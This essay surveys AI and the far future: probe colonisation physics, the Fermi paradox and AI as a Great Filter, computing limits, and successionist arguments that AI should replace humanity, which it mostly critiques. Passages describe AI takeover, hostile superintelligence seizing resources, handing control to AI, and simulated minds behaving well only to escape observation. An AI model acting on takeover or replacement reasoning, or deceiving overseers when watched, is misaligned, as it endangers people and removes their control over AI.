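where u is the effective speed of the exhaust, m0 is the mass before braking and m1 is the mass left afterwards. The exhaust of a good fission rocket would move at about 4 per cent of the speed of light. Stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light would then take a rocket of 31 tonnes. The table gives the results for three kinds of rocket, with rounded-up masses. The last column is how long the launchers would need the swarm's entire output.

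| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Launch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

Faster probes can reach more galaxies because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away at increasing speed. With the 500-tonne replicator, the launches would take about 900 to 11,000 years, which is still very short for a civilisation hoping to last millions.

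Armstrong and Sandberg consider their figures for dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the design. At 99 per cent of light speed, a speck of dust can hit a probe with the force of a grenade. They estimate that about 31 probes would have to set out for one to reach the farthest galaxies, and round this up to 40. The number rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as many dangerous specks would require about 700 trillion probes. The rocket's mass is nearly as sensitive to its efficiency. Halving the efficiency of the fission rocket would increase its mass from 31 tonnes to about 9,600, though a Dyson swarm could still launch all the probes within about a week.

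The probes also have to work when they arrive. A journey of four billion light-years at half the speed of light takes more than eight billion years, nearly twice the age of the Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg reason that machines able to stay inert between stars could probably do so between galaxies. But a probe's data would pick up errors on the way, so the probe would need either a working repair system or a far more durable form of memory. Sending probes straight to their targets would make it easier to keep a founding goal, because only two or three generations of machines would separate the farthest colony from home.

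### Expanding civilisations and the empty sky

If machines from Earth could do all this, machines from elsewhere could have done it already. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. At 99 per cent of light speed, with a head start of five billion years, the number is 388 million. Nobody has found such a probe. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) also cites the G-HAT survey, which looked for galaxies where a civilisation had turned much of the starlight into waste heat and found no obvious examples.

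This mismatch is a version of the *Fermi paradox*. The *Great Filter* is whatever usually stops lifeless matter from becoming a lasting, expanding civilisation. It could come early, if life or intelligence rarely develops, or late, if civilisations like ours usually end before they spread.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) propose in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that expanding civilisations exist but are too far away for us to see yet. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it spreads at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it occupies and stops only when it meets another. Their model has three parameters: how often such civilisations arise, how fast they expand, and how steeply the chance of one appearing rises with time.

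The steepness comes from the idea that evolution must pass several *hard steps*, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing all n of them within a time T is proportional to T^n. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate for n. A planet that stayed habitable ten times as long as Earth would then be about a million times as likely to produce advanced life. The smallest stars can last 20 trillion years, against about 10 billion for the Sun, so most advanced life should appear far in the future, which makes humanity look strangely early.

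The proposed explanation is that a civilisation can evolve under an empty sky only before grabby civilisations have filled the universe. Hanson and colleagues use the date at which humanity appeared to estimate how often grabby civilisations arise, and the empty sky to estimate how fast they spread. Suppose one starts a billion light-years away and spreads at 90 per cent of the speed of light. Its first light reaches us after a billion years, and its machines arrive 110 million years later. If it spread at half the speed of light, we would have a billion years to see it coming. Because we see none, they conclude that grabby civilisations probably expand at more than half the speed of light. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

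The model assumes that planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. If almost none can, humanity may not be early and there is less need for a deadline. It also assumes that our date is typical of the dates when grabby civilisations begin, though nobody knows whether humanity or its machines will start one.

### Garrett's 200 years

The astronomer Michael Garrett puts the filter much closer to the present. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests that civilisations develop superintelligent AI before they can live securely on more than one planet, and that this usually ends them within 100 to 200 years of their becoming detectable by radio. He uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fraction that have suitable planets, the chances of life, intelligence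 and technology, and the length of time L that a civilisation transmits. With optimistic values for everything except L, the number of civilisations transmitting in our galaxy is

N ≈ 0.01 × L

so if L is 100 to 200 years, there are only one or two at a time, and we would probably hear nothing.

This shows that short lifetimes are compatible with the silence, but *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) finds that much longer ones, of about 5,000 to 100,000 years, also fit. The biological terms matter even more. Garrett's values for them multiply to one in ten, but he says biologists often suggest values many orders of magnitude lower. If the product were one in a million, there would be only about one civilisation in the galaxy at a time, even if civilisations lasted ten million years.

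A more basic objection is that an AI that destroyed its makers and then spread through space wouldn't explain the silence. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a 2012 forum post about unfriendly AI (UFAI), takes this point from Robin Hanson, who wrote that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Armstrong made a similar argument in 2014 in *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*. The more firmly someone believes that AI regularly replaces its makers and expands, the more they should expect civilisations like ours to arise rarely.

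Garrett partly anticipates this. He accepts that AI without its makers would be well suited to space travel, but takes the absence of galaxy-wide civilisations as evidence that the filter destroys both the makers and their machines. This would make sense if AI systems usually lost their makers before becoming self-sufficient, but that would have to happen almost everywhere. Armstrong and Sandberg's project takes only a few decades once a civilisation can automate it, so even a few survivors could spread throughout space.

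Another possible reply is that the machines expand too fast for us to see them coming. A commenter under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* notes that machines crossing the galaxy at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light would arrive only about a hundred years after the first light from their home. Another commenter answers that if such machines were common, they would have claimed most planets long ago, and nearly all the civilisations that arose under an empty sky would have done so much earlier than ours. Fast expansion can therefore explain why we see no expanding AIs only if they are rare enough to have left large gaps, as in Hanson's model.

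An AI might also have no reason to expand, for example if it only wanted a number in its own memory to stay high. Some AIs may well be like that, but nearly all of them would have to be to explain the silence, and others might expand to have backups in case their star exploded or to stop rivals from expanding first.

Ivliev thinks machines would expand, but quietly. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, roughly what a square kilometre of solar collectors near the Earth receives in nine hours. It could cross the galaxy in ten million years. He argues that almost any civilisation that valued its own survival or knowledge would think backups worth this small amount of energy. A dormant probe on an asteroid would be very hard to notice, and few people have looked. But Ivliev concludes that probably no old civilisation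 of this kind arose close enough to reach us, because so many of its probes should be here by now.

*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) reports that AI dominates the Milky Way in most of its simulations, and suggests that such an AI would ignore biological life or just study it. That might explain why nobody has contacted us, but it wouldn't hide a large civilisation's waste heat.

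Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, offers a different explanation from the one he gave a year earlier. Machine civilisations may last for aeons but soon stop using any technology we can detect. If technology improves at a rate α, the time for which we can detect it is

τ = (1/α) × ln(Kmax/Kmin)

where Kmin and Kmax are the lowest and highest levels of technology that we can recognise. He takes the highest to be a million times the lowest. If technology doubles every five years, τ is about 100 years, and if it doubles every year, τ is about 20. This works well for radio, which civilisations can replace with something better. It works less well for waste heat, and Garrett himself recommends searching for the heat of very large structures.

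So the silence is evidence against a universe full of maximisers that started nearby long ago, but it is little evidence of how long AI systems from Earth would last. It may also have nothing to do with AI. Ivliev's survey of explanations includes an argument by Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord that we are uncertain enough about the origins of life and intelligence that we could plausibly be alone.

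### When the energy runs out

A civilisation that spread to other stars would escape the death of the Sun, but eventually all the stars will burn out too. The physicists Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin described this future in *A Dying Universe* (1997), which is the source of the rough dates given below for the last stars and black holes.

| Event | Years from now |
|---|---|
| Earth becomes too hot for complex life | 1.1 billion |
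| Sun becomes a red giant | about 5 billion |
| Ordinary star formation ends | up to about 10^14 |
| Protons decay, if they do | more than 10^34 |
| Largest black holes evaporate | about 10^100 |

Nine copies of a founding mind, repaired every year, would typically go without an error for about eighty times as long as stars will keep forming. By then the civilisation would have to get its energy from stored fuel, dead stars or matter falling into black holes.

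Proton decay would be harder to survive, because all ordinary atoms contain protons. Some theories predict that protons decay, but no one has observed it, and experimental results imply that if protons do decay, their average lifetime is more than 10^34 years. Copying would not help, because every copy and every repair robot would be made of the same decaying matter. If protons are stable, machines and monuments would not face this limit, but the machines would still need energy to run.

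### The price of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum cost for erasing information. Erasing a bit resets a memory cell to 0 whether it held 0 or 1 before. Two possible states become one, and to make up for this, some disorder has to leave the memory, normally as heat. The least energy this can take is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, the cost is 2.9×10^-21 joules. At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space today, it is 2.6×10^-23 joules, or 111 times less. The Sun's whole output would therefore pay for about 1.3×10^47 erasures a second in a warm room, or 1.5×10^49 in the cold of space.

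The drawback of computing in the cold is that cold objects radiate heat very slowly. A computer at 2.7 kelvin would absorb as much radiation from space as it gave off. At 3 kelvin, getting rid of the Sun's entire output would take a surface as large as that of a sphere nearly half a light-year in radius, so a cold civilisation must either be enormous or compute slowly.

In principle, a machine can compute without erasing anything by keeping enough information to run each step backwards, and such steps have no minimum energy requirement. But correcting an error normally means overwriting the wrong bit, which erases it. Five copies of the founding mind would pick up about five million wrong bits a year, and correcting them at 300 kelvin would take at least 1.4×10^-14 joules. That is very little energy, but a civilisation with a fixed supply can't use even that much every year for ever.

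### Dyson's endless thought

In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that a finite store of energy could support an infinite number of thoughts. He assumed that the universe would expand forever and cool without limit. A creature could cool with it, thinking more slowly but using less energy per thought. Because cold bodies shed heat slowly, it would also have to sleep for longer and longer periods to get rid of its waste heat.

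Suppose the creature's temperature falls in proportion to t^-0.4, where t is time, and the share of time it spends awake falls at the same rate. In Dyson's model, the speed of thought while awake and the energy used per thought are both proportional to temperature. On average, the creature then thinks at a rate proportional to t^-0.8 and uses energy at a rate proportional to t^-1.2. Over all future time, the total number of thoughts grows without limit, while the total energy used approaches a fixed limit. Eventually, the elapsed time must grow 32-fold for the total number of thoughts to double. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could continue indefinitely on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

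In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman used this to argue against Dyson in *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (2000). If the acceleration continues, a civilisation can collect matter and energy from only a limited region. Space will also never cool below around 10^-30 kelvin, because the acceleration produces a very faint radiation. Erasing a bit would therefore always take a minimum amount of energy, however long a civilisation waited. Converting the whole mass of the Sun into energy would provide enough for roughly 10^100 erasures.

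Krauss and Starkman also argued that Dyson's plan would fail even if the expansion of the universe didn't accelerate. The creature needs an alarm clock to end each sleep, and a clock that runs for ever on finite energy eventually becomes unreliable. Quantum mechanics allows a finite object only certain energy levels, so eventually it can't cool any further. Dyson later accepted this for digital life, but thought that analogue life, which doesn't store its memories as separate bits, might still go on for ever if the expansion didn't accelerate. Present AI systems are digital, so this exception wouldn't apply to AI of the same kind.

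Even so, 10^100 erasures would be enough for a civilisation that used a trillion trillion of them every second to continue for more than 10^68 years. The limit matters most to anyone who thinks that only an endless civilisation would count as lasting.

### Sleeping until the universe cools

If erasing bits will take so much less energy later, a civilisation might gather resources now and save them. Armstrong and Sandberg, with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, proposed this in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017). They called it *aestivation*, the word for animals sleeping through a hot season. Space would take over a trillion years to cool from 2.7 kelvin to its minimum, but waiting until then could allow about 10^30 times as many erasures for the same energy. They suggested that this might also explain why we see no signs of other civilisations, because old ones could be dormant.

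Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the civilisation would gain nothing by waiting. The calculation assumes that a computer can get rid of its disorder only by heating the background radiation. But the universe today is full of things far from maximum disorder, and these can absorb it instead. For example, a computer with a supply of blank memory, all zeros, can swap an unwanted random bit for a blank one. This uses up one blank bit, however warm or cold space is.

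A civilisation could also lose resources by waiting. Stars would keep burning their fuel unless somebody stopped them, more galaxies would move out of reach every year, and a sleeping civilisation would need guards against any that stayed awake. It might still have other reasons to wait, such as wanting its last members to live as late as possible, but waiting would not let it do 10^30 times as much thinking.

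### What would remain if the machines failed early

AI systems might run out of salvaged chips before they learned to make new ones, and so never get as far as Mercury. In *The Silurian Hypothesis* (2018), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank asked whether geologists could tell if another species had built an industry on Earth many millions of years before humans. To answer this, they worked out what an industrial civilisation leaves in the ground.

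"The Silurian Hypothesis" concludes that humanity's traces will be clear but will in many respects resemble those of natural events. About 56 million years ago, for example, the planet warmed suddenly when a large release of carbon changed the chemistry of the oceans. Burning fossil fuels leaves a similar chemical signal in rock. Plastics and unusual synthetic compounds would be better evidence of industry, if they lasted.

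Buildings and machines would mostly disappear much sooner. Weather wears down the surface, and the movement of the Earth's crust buries or destroys what is left. The review *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) reports Schmidt and Frank's conclusion that we would be unlikely to find artefacts from a civilisation more than about 4 million years old. It also reports that all the pollution of the industrial age would fit into a centimetre of sediment.

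That centimetre represents about 300 years. At the same rate, a population of AI systems that kept going for 41 years on salvaged chips would add a little over a millimetre. A geologist in the distant future would probably mistake it for the top of the human layer. The best clue might be a thin band with traces of metalworking but none of farming. Even that would be hard to recognise, because salvagers would mostly reuse things people had made.

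Objects in space can last far longer, depending on where they are. Ivliev describes a data-centre satellite that SpaceX unveiled in June 2026 for an orbit about 600 kilometres up. Without engines to hold it there, such a satellite would fall within decades because of drag from the thin air. The Moon has almost no air and no moving plates, so the landers people left there should survive for millions of years, until tiny meteorites wear them away.

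Five spacecraft are leaving the solar system: Pioneer 10 and 11, Voyager 1 and 2, and New Horizons. Voyager 1 travels at about 17 kilometres a second, nearly 9,000 times slower than the slowest of Armstrong and Sandberg's probes, and will take about 40,000 years to pass within two light-years of another star. Its power supply will fail long before then, and it can't build or repair anything. But Voyager 1 and 2 each carry a gold-plated record of music and greetings in 55 languages, which may last a billion years, about as long as complex life has left on Earth.

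## A successor made on purpose

Some engineers and philosophers have proposed that people design a population of AI systems to take their place. Unlike the gold-plated records on Voyager 1 and 2, which preserve human music, these systems could also add to it. A few proponents think of this as insurance against disaster. Others think the systems could be so much better than people that people ought to make way for them.

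### From "mind children" to Homo sapiens 2.0

Hans Moravec gave the idea its best-known image in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected human culture, which had always depended on human bodies and brains, to move into machines that could learn and reproduce faster. He called these machines the children of our minds. Their ageing parents would live off their work for a while and then quietly fade away. In *Scientific American* in 1994, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that robots would inherit the Earth and that they would be our children. He hoped people might gradually become these robots, and he thought the contents of a mind might be small enough to transfer. Experiments suggested that people learn no faster than about two bits a second. At that rate, a century of learning for twelve hours a day comes to about three billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. But this estimate counts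 only what someone could later recall in a test, and leaves out the brain needed to recall it.

Parents die whether or not they have children, but a species doesn't have to die out when it builds clever machines. Comparing AI successors to children hides this difference and makes the end of humanity sound natural.

In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), the philosopher Eric Dietrich argues that humanity should come to an end because people do terrible damage to other species and to one another, and much of this cruelty is inherited. He cites research in which the best predictor of child abuse was the presence of a stepfather, and compares this with langur monkeys, among which a new dominant male kills his predecessor's infants. He doubts that education can cure behaviour with such deep roots. Once scientists know which algorithms run the human mind, he suggests, humans could die out with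 some dignity after building "Homo sapiens 2.0", machines with humanity's art, science and best moral theories but without at least some of the algorithms responsible for its worst behaviour.

His evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Behaviour can have evolutionary causes and still respond to laws and upbringing. Homicide rates in western Europe have fallen more than tenfold since the late Middle Ages, much too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. Machines wouldn't necessarily be gentle with other species either, since the waste heat from enough industry would kill wildlife whoever owned the factories.

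Dietrich spends more of his essay on the objection that the machines would be dull. To keep them free of bigotry, their makers would give them a purely scientific view of the world. People arrived at that view slowly, after believing in sun gods and thunder gods, but the machines would have it from the start. According to the objection, they could feel awe, but nothing would prompt it, so they would make no art or profound science and would just go on being good and building slightly better versions of themselves. Dietrich calls this "Weinberg's Problem", after the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more it also seems pointless.

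Dietrich replies that philosophy would rescue them. He thinks the machines would be conscious and no more able than people to explain why. They would notice that Aristotle is still worth arguing with about ethics, though his biology is long out of date. If they began to ask why these questions never go away, they might start to feel wonder. Szeider's experiments lend this a little support, because Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised every time he left it to itself, though it had learned to do so from human writing. Dietrich's reply would fail for a civilisation that solved the problem of consciousness, unless it found another mystery.

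Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave the planet to artificial creatures. The argument doesn't depend on human wickedness. It starts from the principle that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if they can do so with a comparatively small sacrifice. Shiller supposes that engineers will be able to create artificial creatures with whatever traits they choose, so these creatures could have better lives than people would have had with the same resources. Even on its own terms, the argument couldn't justify killing or coercing anyone, because the harm to existing people would then be enormous.

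### Successionism as a movement

Successionism has since spread beyond philosophy journals. Sigal Samuel described its supporters in the Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). A newsletter extract, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, recounts that the Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "speciesist" in 2015 for objecting to a takeover by digital minds. In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which he describes as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems.

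The movement's most distinguished scientist is Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, in 2025. In an interview that year with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable. He reasoned that nobody runs the world, so nobody can stop AI research, and that researchers will work out how intelligence works and continue past the human level. In the long run, he argued, the most intelligent beings will gain the most power. Even if he is right about all of this, it doesn't follow that the result will be good.

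Sutton's moral argument again compares AIs to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts a Wall Street Journal essay, quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. They wouldn't, but they do want schools, police and courts, and they would object if the child planned to kill the neighbours. When the essayist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton began by saying that there was nothing sacred about human DNA. Most people who object to mass killing would agree, so that point doesn't answer their objection.

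Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants humanity's heir to be what he calls a *Worthy Successor*, an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future in their place. He has emphasised two traits, sentience and the power to keep developing new abilities and new kinds of experience. He connects the second with *potentia*, the philosopher Spinoza's term for a being's powers to persist and act.

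The second trait is easier to test, because researchers can count new abilities as they appear. But a worthy successor and an awful one could both have it. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would also develop every useful ability it could, probably faster than a civilisation that spent time on art. Whether a successor is worthy therefore depends almost entirely on sentience, for which no accepted test exists. Even a reliable test wouldn't be enough, since a maximiser that felt pleasure at each paperclip would have both traits. Faggella might call such a mind too narrow, but he would then need another standard for which experiences are worth having. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, says he would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were clearly many distinct individuals, which would at least rule out a single mind with a single obsession.

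Faggella hosted some of these supporters at an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. He told them that humanity is like a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, and asked whether people should let AI carry the flame if AI could take it much further. The audience applauded loudly. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did staff of think tanks that shape American AI policy, and *The people who want AI to replace humanity* concludes that the view isn't fringe. But attendance is weak evidence of agreement. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, attended and argued that AI should remain a tool, though Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

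The label also leaves out people who would like humanity to turn into something else. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that many influential technologists reject successionism but still want posthumans to take over from the biological species, so long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. A 2017 blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, fits this description. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes his guess that people will either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out how to merge with it. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.) Musk used the same image in an October 2026 post, quoted in Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), where he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a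 great success for a biological bootloader.

### The argument for replacement, step by step

Most of these proposals rely on some version of the following argument:

1. The value of a life doesn't depend on its species, or on whether it runs on cells or chips.
2. AI systems could have more of whatever makes lives valuable than people have.
3. So a world of AI systems could be better than a world of people.
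4. People have strong reason to bring about the better world, so they should let AI replace them.

Moral philosophers widely accept the claim about species. It would be wrong to torture an alien that could feel pain, whatever its genes. The claim about chips is much less secure. Anil Seth could agree that species is irrelevant and still expect a computer to feel nothing, because he thinks consciousness is tied to being alive. Someone can therefore reject the whole argument without being prejudiced in favour of humans.

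If AI systems can have anything of value, there is a good case that they could have more of it than people do. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe possible digital minds that would turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people do. Such a mind might run a thousand times as fast as a brain, like Hanson's ems, and never need housing or get toothache. But how much better its world would be depends on how value adds up. It would be far better if a million copies of the same pleasant afternoon are worth a million times as much as one, but the copies may add very little if most of the value comes from variety or from relationships between particular individuals.

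Uncertainty about sentience makes the bet much worse. Suppose only sentient beings can make a world valuable, and there is a 15 per cent chance the heirs will be sentient. If they are, their world would have to be almost seven times as good as a human one for the two to match on average, and there would still be an 85 per cent chance of losing everything that mattered. Waiting would help, because people might learn how to detect consciousness in machines. Once humanity is gone, the only beings left that are known to be conscious will be, at most, some animals, which could not check.

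People and AI systems could coexist, so even if a world of AI systems would be better, it doesn't follow that people should disappear. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to digital minds with giving them 99.99 per cent and leaving people the rest. For someone who only wants to maximise total well-being, the second arrangement is about 99.99 per cent as good. People could live very well on their share, because the economy would be vastly richer. The Earth absorbs an even smaller share of the Sun's output, about one part in three billion, so a civilisation with a Dyson swarm would gain almost nothing by taking that sunlight. Shiller's argument is stronger if the AI systems have only one planet to live on, since they would then compete with people for the same land and power.

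A successionist could answer that people would make bad neighbours. Dietrich thinks they would go on destroying other species, and Altman predicts in his post that two species will come into conflict whenever both want to be dominant. These are reasons to limit what people can do, but getting rid of people altogether would need a further argument.

The last step also relies on a disputed view about people who don't exist yet. Some philosophers think one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. If nobody builds the happy machines, no machine misses out, so failing to build them wrongs no one. To reject this, a successionist has to hold that creating happy beings is good in itself, and good enough to justify real sacrifices. Many people believe that adding happy lives makes the world better, but far fewer believe this obliges them to give up having descendants.

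Living people might sacrifice a lot even if nobody died early. Dietrich writes that "we" could exit, as though humanity could take the decision together. Even if 99 per cent of people agreed, about 80 million would not. They might want children, or be working on things they hoped others would finish. They could object for these reasons without thinking humans superior to machines.

Somebody could accept that the machines' world would be better and still be justified in refusing to make way for it, because they are attached to humanity. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and he thought people could reasonably take their own side. G. A. Cohen argued more generally that people have reason to keep a particular valuable thing even if they could exchange it for something somewhat better. Few people, for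 example, would trade an old friend for a wittier one. But people have also used attachment to excuse a great deal of cruelty to outsiders, so it can't settle every conflict of interest.

### An heir as an insurance policy

Nearly all these objections become weaker if humanity is going to end anyway, which is the case Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça consider in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024). They regard extinction as a tragedy that people should try to prevent. But if something like runaway climate change or an unstoppable pandemic made it unavoidable, they would like humanoid robots with AI to be ready to carry on what is valuable about human life.

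If humanity has no future, the alternative to such an heir is a world with no people and no machines carrying on their work. A 15 per cent chance that the heir is sentient might then be a good bet, though it would be a poor one if people had to give up their own future for it. Even then, creating heirs that could suffer badly might be worse than leaving none.

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) asks whether the effort of preparing AI successors would do more good if it went into preventing extinction. Let q be the chance that humanity ends, s the chance that the successors would then work as planned, and v the value of their future compared with a human one. Preparing them is worth q × s × v. With invented figures of 10 per cent for q, 20 per cent for s and one half for v, that comes to 0.01, so spending the same money on prevention would be better if it cut the risk of extinction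 by more than one percentage point. Erler accepts that ignoring the worst case altogether could be irresponsible, so the two sides differ mainly about how much to spend.

The chance s would be close to zero today, because no AI is self-sufficient. The policy could work only once that changed, and by then the same machines could threaten humanity as well as serve as its backup.

Erler argues that a hostile superintelligence that ended humanity could also stop people's chosen heirs from taking over. Lavazza and Vilaça respond that the heirs might already be in place and strong enough to resist it. But Erler points out that if people had friendly AI that could defeat the hostile system, they could also use it to save humanity. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the hostile AI might not bother to interfere. Erler finds it strange to rely on a safeguard that works only if the hostile AI allows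 it. He adds that, if Bostrom is right about instrumental goals, the AI would probably try to take the heirs' computers for itself.

Finally, they suggest that the hostile AI might itself be a fairly satisfactory heir. Erler thinks this is possible but unlikely. In the usual scenarios, the AI begins as a powerful tool, probably unconscious, that pursues a goal its makers gave it in ways they didn't foresee. Nobody would have designed it to have value of its own.

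Erler disagrees most deeply with Lavazza and Vilaça about heirs that lack consciousness. Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that such heirs could be *psychologically continuous* with people, meaning that a strong enough chain of memories, beliefs and desires would link a person to a machine. Some philosophers think personal survival requires only such a chain. If they are right, and if an unconscious machine can have beliefs and desires, a person could survive human extinction as what Erler calls an "AI zombie". Survival might even be good for that person, if some things, such as knowledge or excellence, can be good for someone who doesn't experience them.

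Erler finds these assumptions coherent but not fully persuasive. He imagines a person who could live much longer, but only in a state like sleepwalking. That person would gain encyclopaedic knowledge or play the piano superbly without ever being aware of it, and might finish a novel that nobody, including them, would ever consciously read. He thinks few people would want those extra years. He has the same doubts about a world where systems like DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess and Go, advance their fields with no conscious observer.

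The example is a strong argument against hoping to survive as such a machine. It is a weaker argument that the machines' world would have no value, because someone might refuse the sleepwalker's life and still prefer a universe with a finished novel in it to one without. Erler says only that the value might not be substantial. He concludes that the insurance policy makes much more sense if the heirs are conscious, so anyone who likes the plan should want research on how to create machine consciousness and how to test for it. That research would be risky, since the first conscious machines might be miserable.

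### The heir people would actually get

Shiller assumes that makers can give their creatures whatever traits they choose, but AI companies can't do that yet. Anthropic did not intend Claude Opus 4 to fill its conversations with talk of cosmic unity, and training can produce harmful quirks as well as harmless ones. An argument that some possible AI would be a good heir therefore gives little reason to think that the AI companies build will be one.

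People who build AI may also tend to overlook the gap. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that working on a technology you think might be disastrous creates a strong mental conflict. Ideas that relieve this conflict will tend to spread, especially if, like successionism, they make AI researchers heroes and promise a good future. This explains why somebody might believe successionism for bad reasons, but it doesn't show that successionism is false. Its supporters can likewise reply that evolution has given people a powerful bias in favour of continuing to exist.

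Many people in the industry seem more resigned than enthusiastic. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo (*Handing over humanity*, 2026) that he didn't want rule by an AI, with luck a benevolent one, but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. He was more afraid that everyone might die. Critics call the plan to let AI take charge "handoverism". Zvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that people don't want it but have no better plan. But Jan Leike of Anthropic denies that there is a silent consensus in its favour, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to keep control with the help of AI monitoring. Such a handover would leave people alive, so it isn't succession in Faggella's sense, but it would let the AI decide whether succession came next.

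In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asks whether an *unaligned* AI, one that doesn't want what its makers want, could still be a good successor to humanity. He separates this from the question of whether an AI deserves moral concern, because people easily confuse the two. An AI could deserve not to suffer without that being a reason to let it inherit the future. Christiano worries that sympathy for AI systems will lead people to trust them with everything.

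He also thinks some unaligned AIs might be good heirs, and that finding out which could be very useful. If people knew how to build such an AI, they would have a fallback if alignment failed. He explores the possibility of evolving minds in a simulated world, under pressures like those that produced humans. Their makers could watch how the simulated civilisation decided whether to trust minds that it had made itself. If it treated those minds generously, that would be some reason to trust it. But a clever civilisation might guess that it was in a simulation and behave well only to get out.

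Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, is more optimistic about AI that nobody has chosen so carefully. In 2024 posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, he questioned whether a future run by unaligned AIs would be much worse than a human one to a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible. He argued that people mostly spend their money on themselves and their families and very little on maximising well-being. Unaligned AIs might well be conscious, and they might share many human values after learning from human writing, so the two futures could turn out about equally good.

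The main difficulty is that a few altruists might matter more than everybody else. Suppose that resources spent deliberately on creating good lives produce k times as much well-being as resources spent on other things. If a civilisation spends a share a of its resources in this way, and p is the chance that its members are sentient, the expected value of its future is

V = p × (1 − a + ak)

The table assumes, purely for illustration, that k is 1,000.

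| Who inherits | Chance of sentience (p) | Share spent on creating good lives (a) | Expected value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 1% | 11 |
| AIs with no altruists | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| AIs with no altruists | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| AIs as altruistic as people | 50% | 1% | 5.5 |
| AIs twice as altruistic as people | 50% | 2% | 10.5 |

If deliberate altruism is this effective, Barnett's conclusion depends on whether the AIs would include altruists, and the self-interest of ordinary people hardly matters. If k is close to 1, altruists make little difference, and the comparison depends mostly on sentience. The formula ignores suffering, which could make either future worse than nothing. It also counts only well-being, so it will be of little use to someone who cares about justice or the survival of particular cultures.

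Christiano and Barnett both treat the AI's character as an empirical question, but they disagree about what to expect by default. Christiano thinks a good heir would take careful work to identify, while Barnett thinks an ordinary product of training might be good enough. Experiments with present-day models don't strongly support either view. Larger models tended to show an aversion to gaining power by force, but some also attacked a neighbour when food ran out. Nobody knows whether any of these models feels anything.

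### Letters to the heir

A few people have tried to influence successor AIs by writing to them. Chakrabarti's *Epistle to the Successor* (2025) revises a 2023 letter by James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller. Chakrabarti hopes his version will end up in the training data of future systems. He asks the AI not to kill or enslave people or ruin the conditions they need to survive. Because he assumes it will neither love nor hate people, he appeals mostly to its interests. Alexey Turchin had earlier written a message meant to persuade even a paperclip maximiser.

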